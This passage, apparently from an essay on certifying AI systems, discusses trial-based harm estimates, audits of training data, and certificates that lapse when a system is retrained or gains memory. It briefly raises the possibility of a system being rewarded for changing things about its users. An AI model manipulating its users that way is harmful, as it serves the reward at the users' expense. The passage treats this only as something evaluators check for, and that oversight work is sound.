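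After a trial, she could certify more. Suppose that 3,000 people use a frozen copy of a system for a week and none of them suffers a certain harm, such as gambling away money they had meant to keep. She could then be about 95 per cent confident that the system would cause this harm to fewer than one in 1,000 similar people over a similar week. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 10,000 victims among ten million users. For her to claim even this much, the trial would need participants who resemble the system's real users and some way to notice the harm.

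An evaluator could use an audit to describe which human data and reactions had reached the system, and a check of the training code could show that the system was not rewarded for changing certain things about its users. She would have to state each finding separately, because none implies the others.

The certificate should also lapse when the developer retrains the system, gives it a memory, connects it to a new source of feedback or offers it to a different group of people. A certificate for a feed that learns from every click might be out of date the same day.
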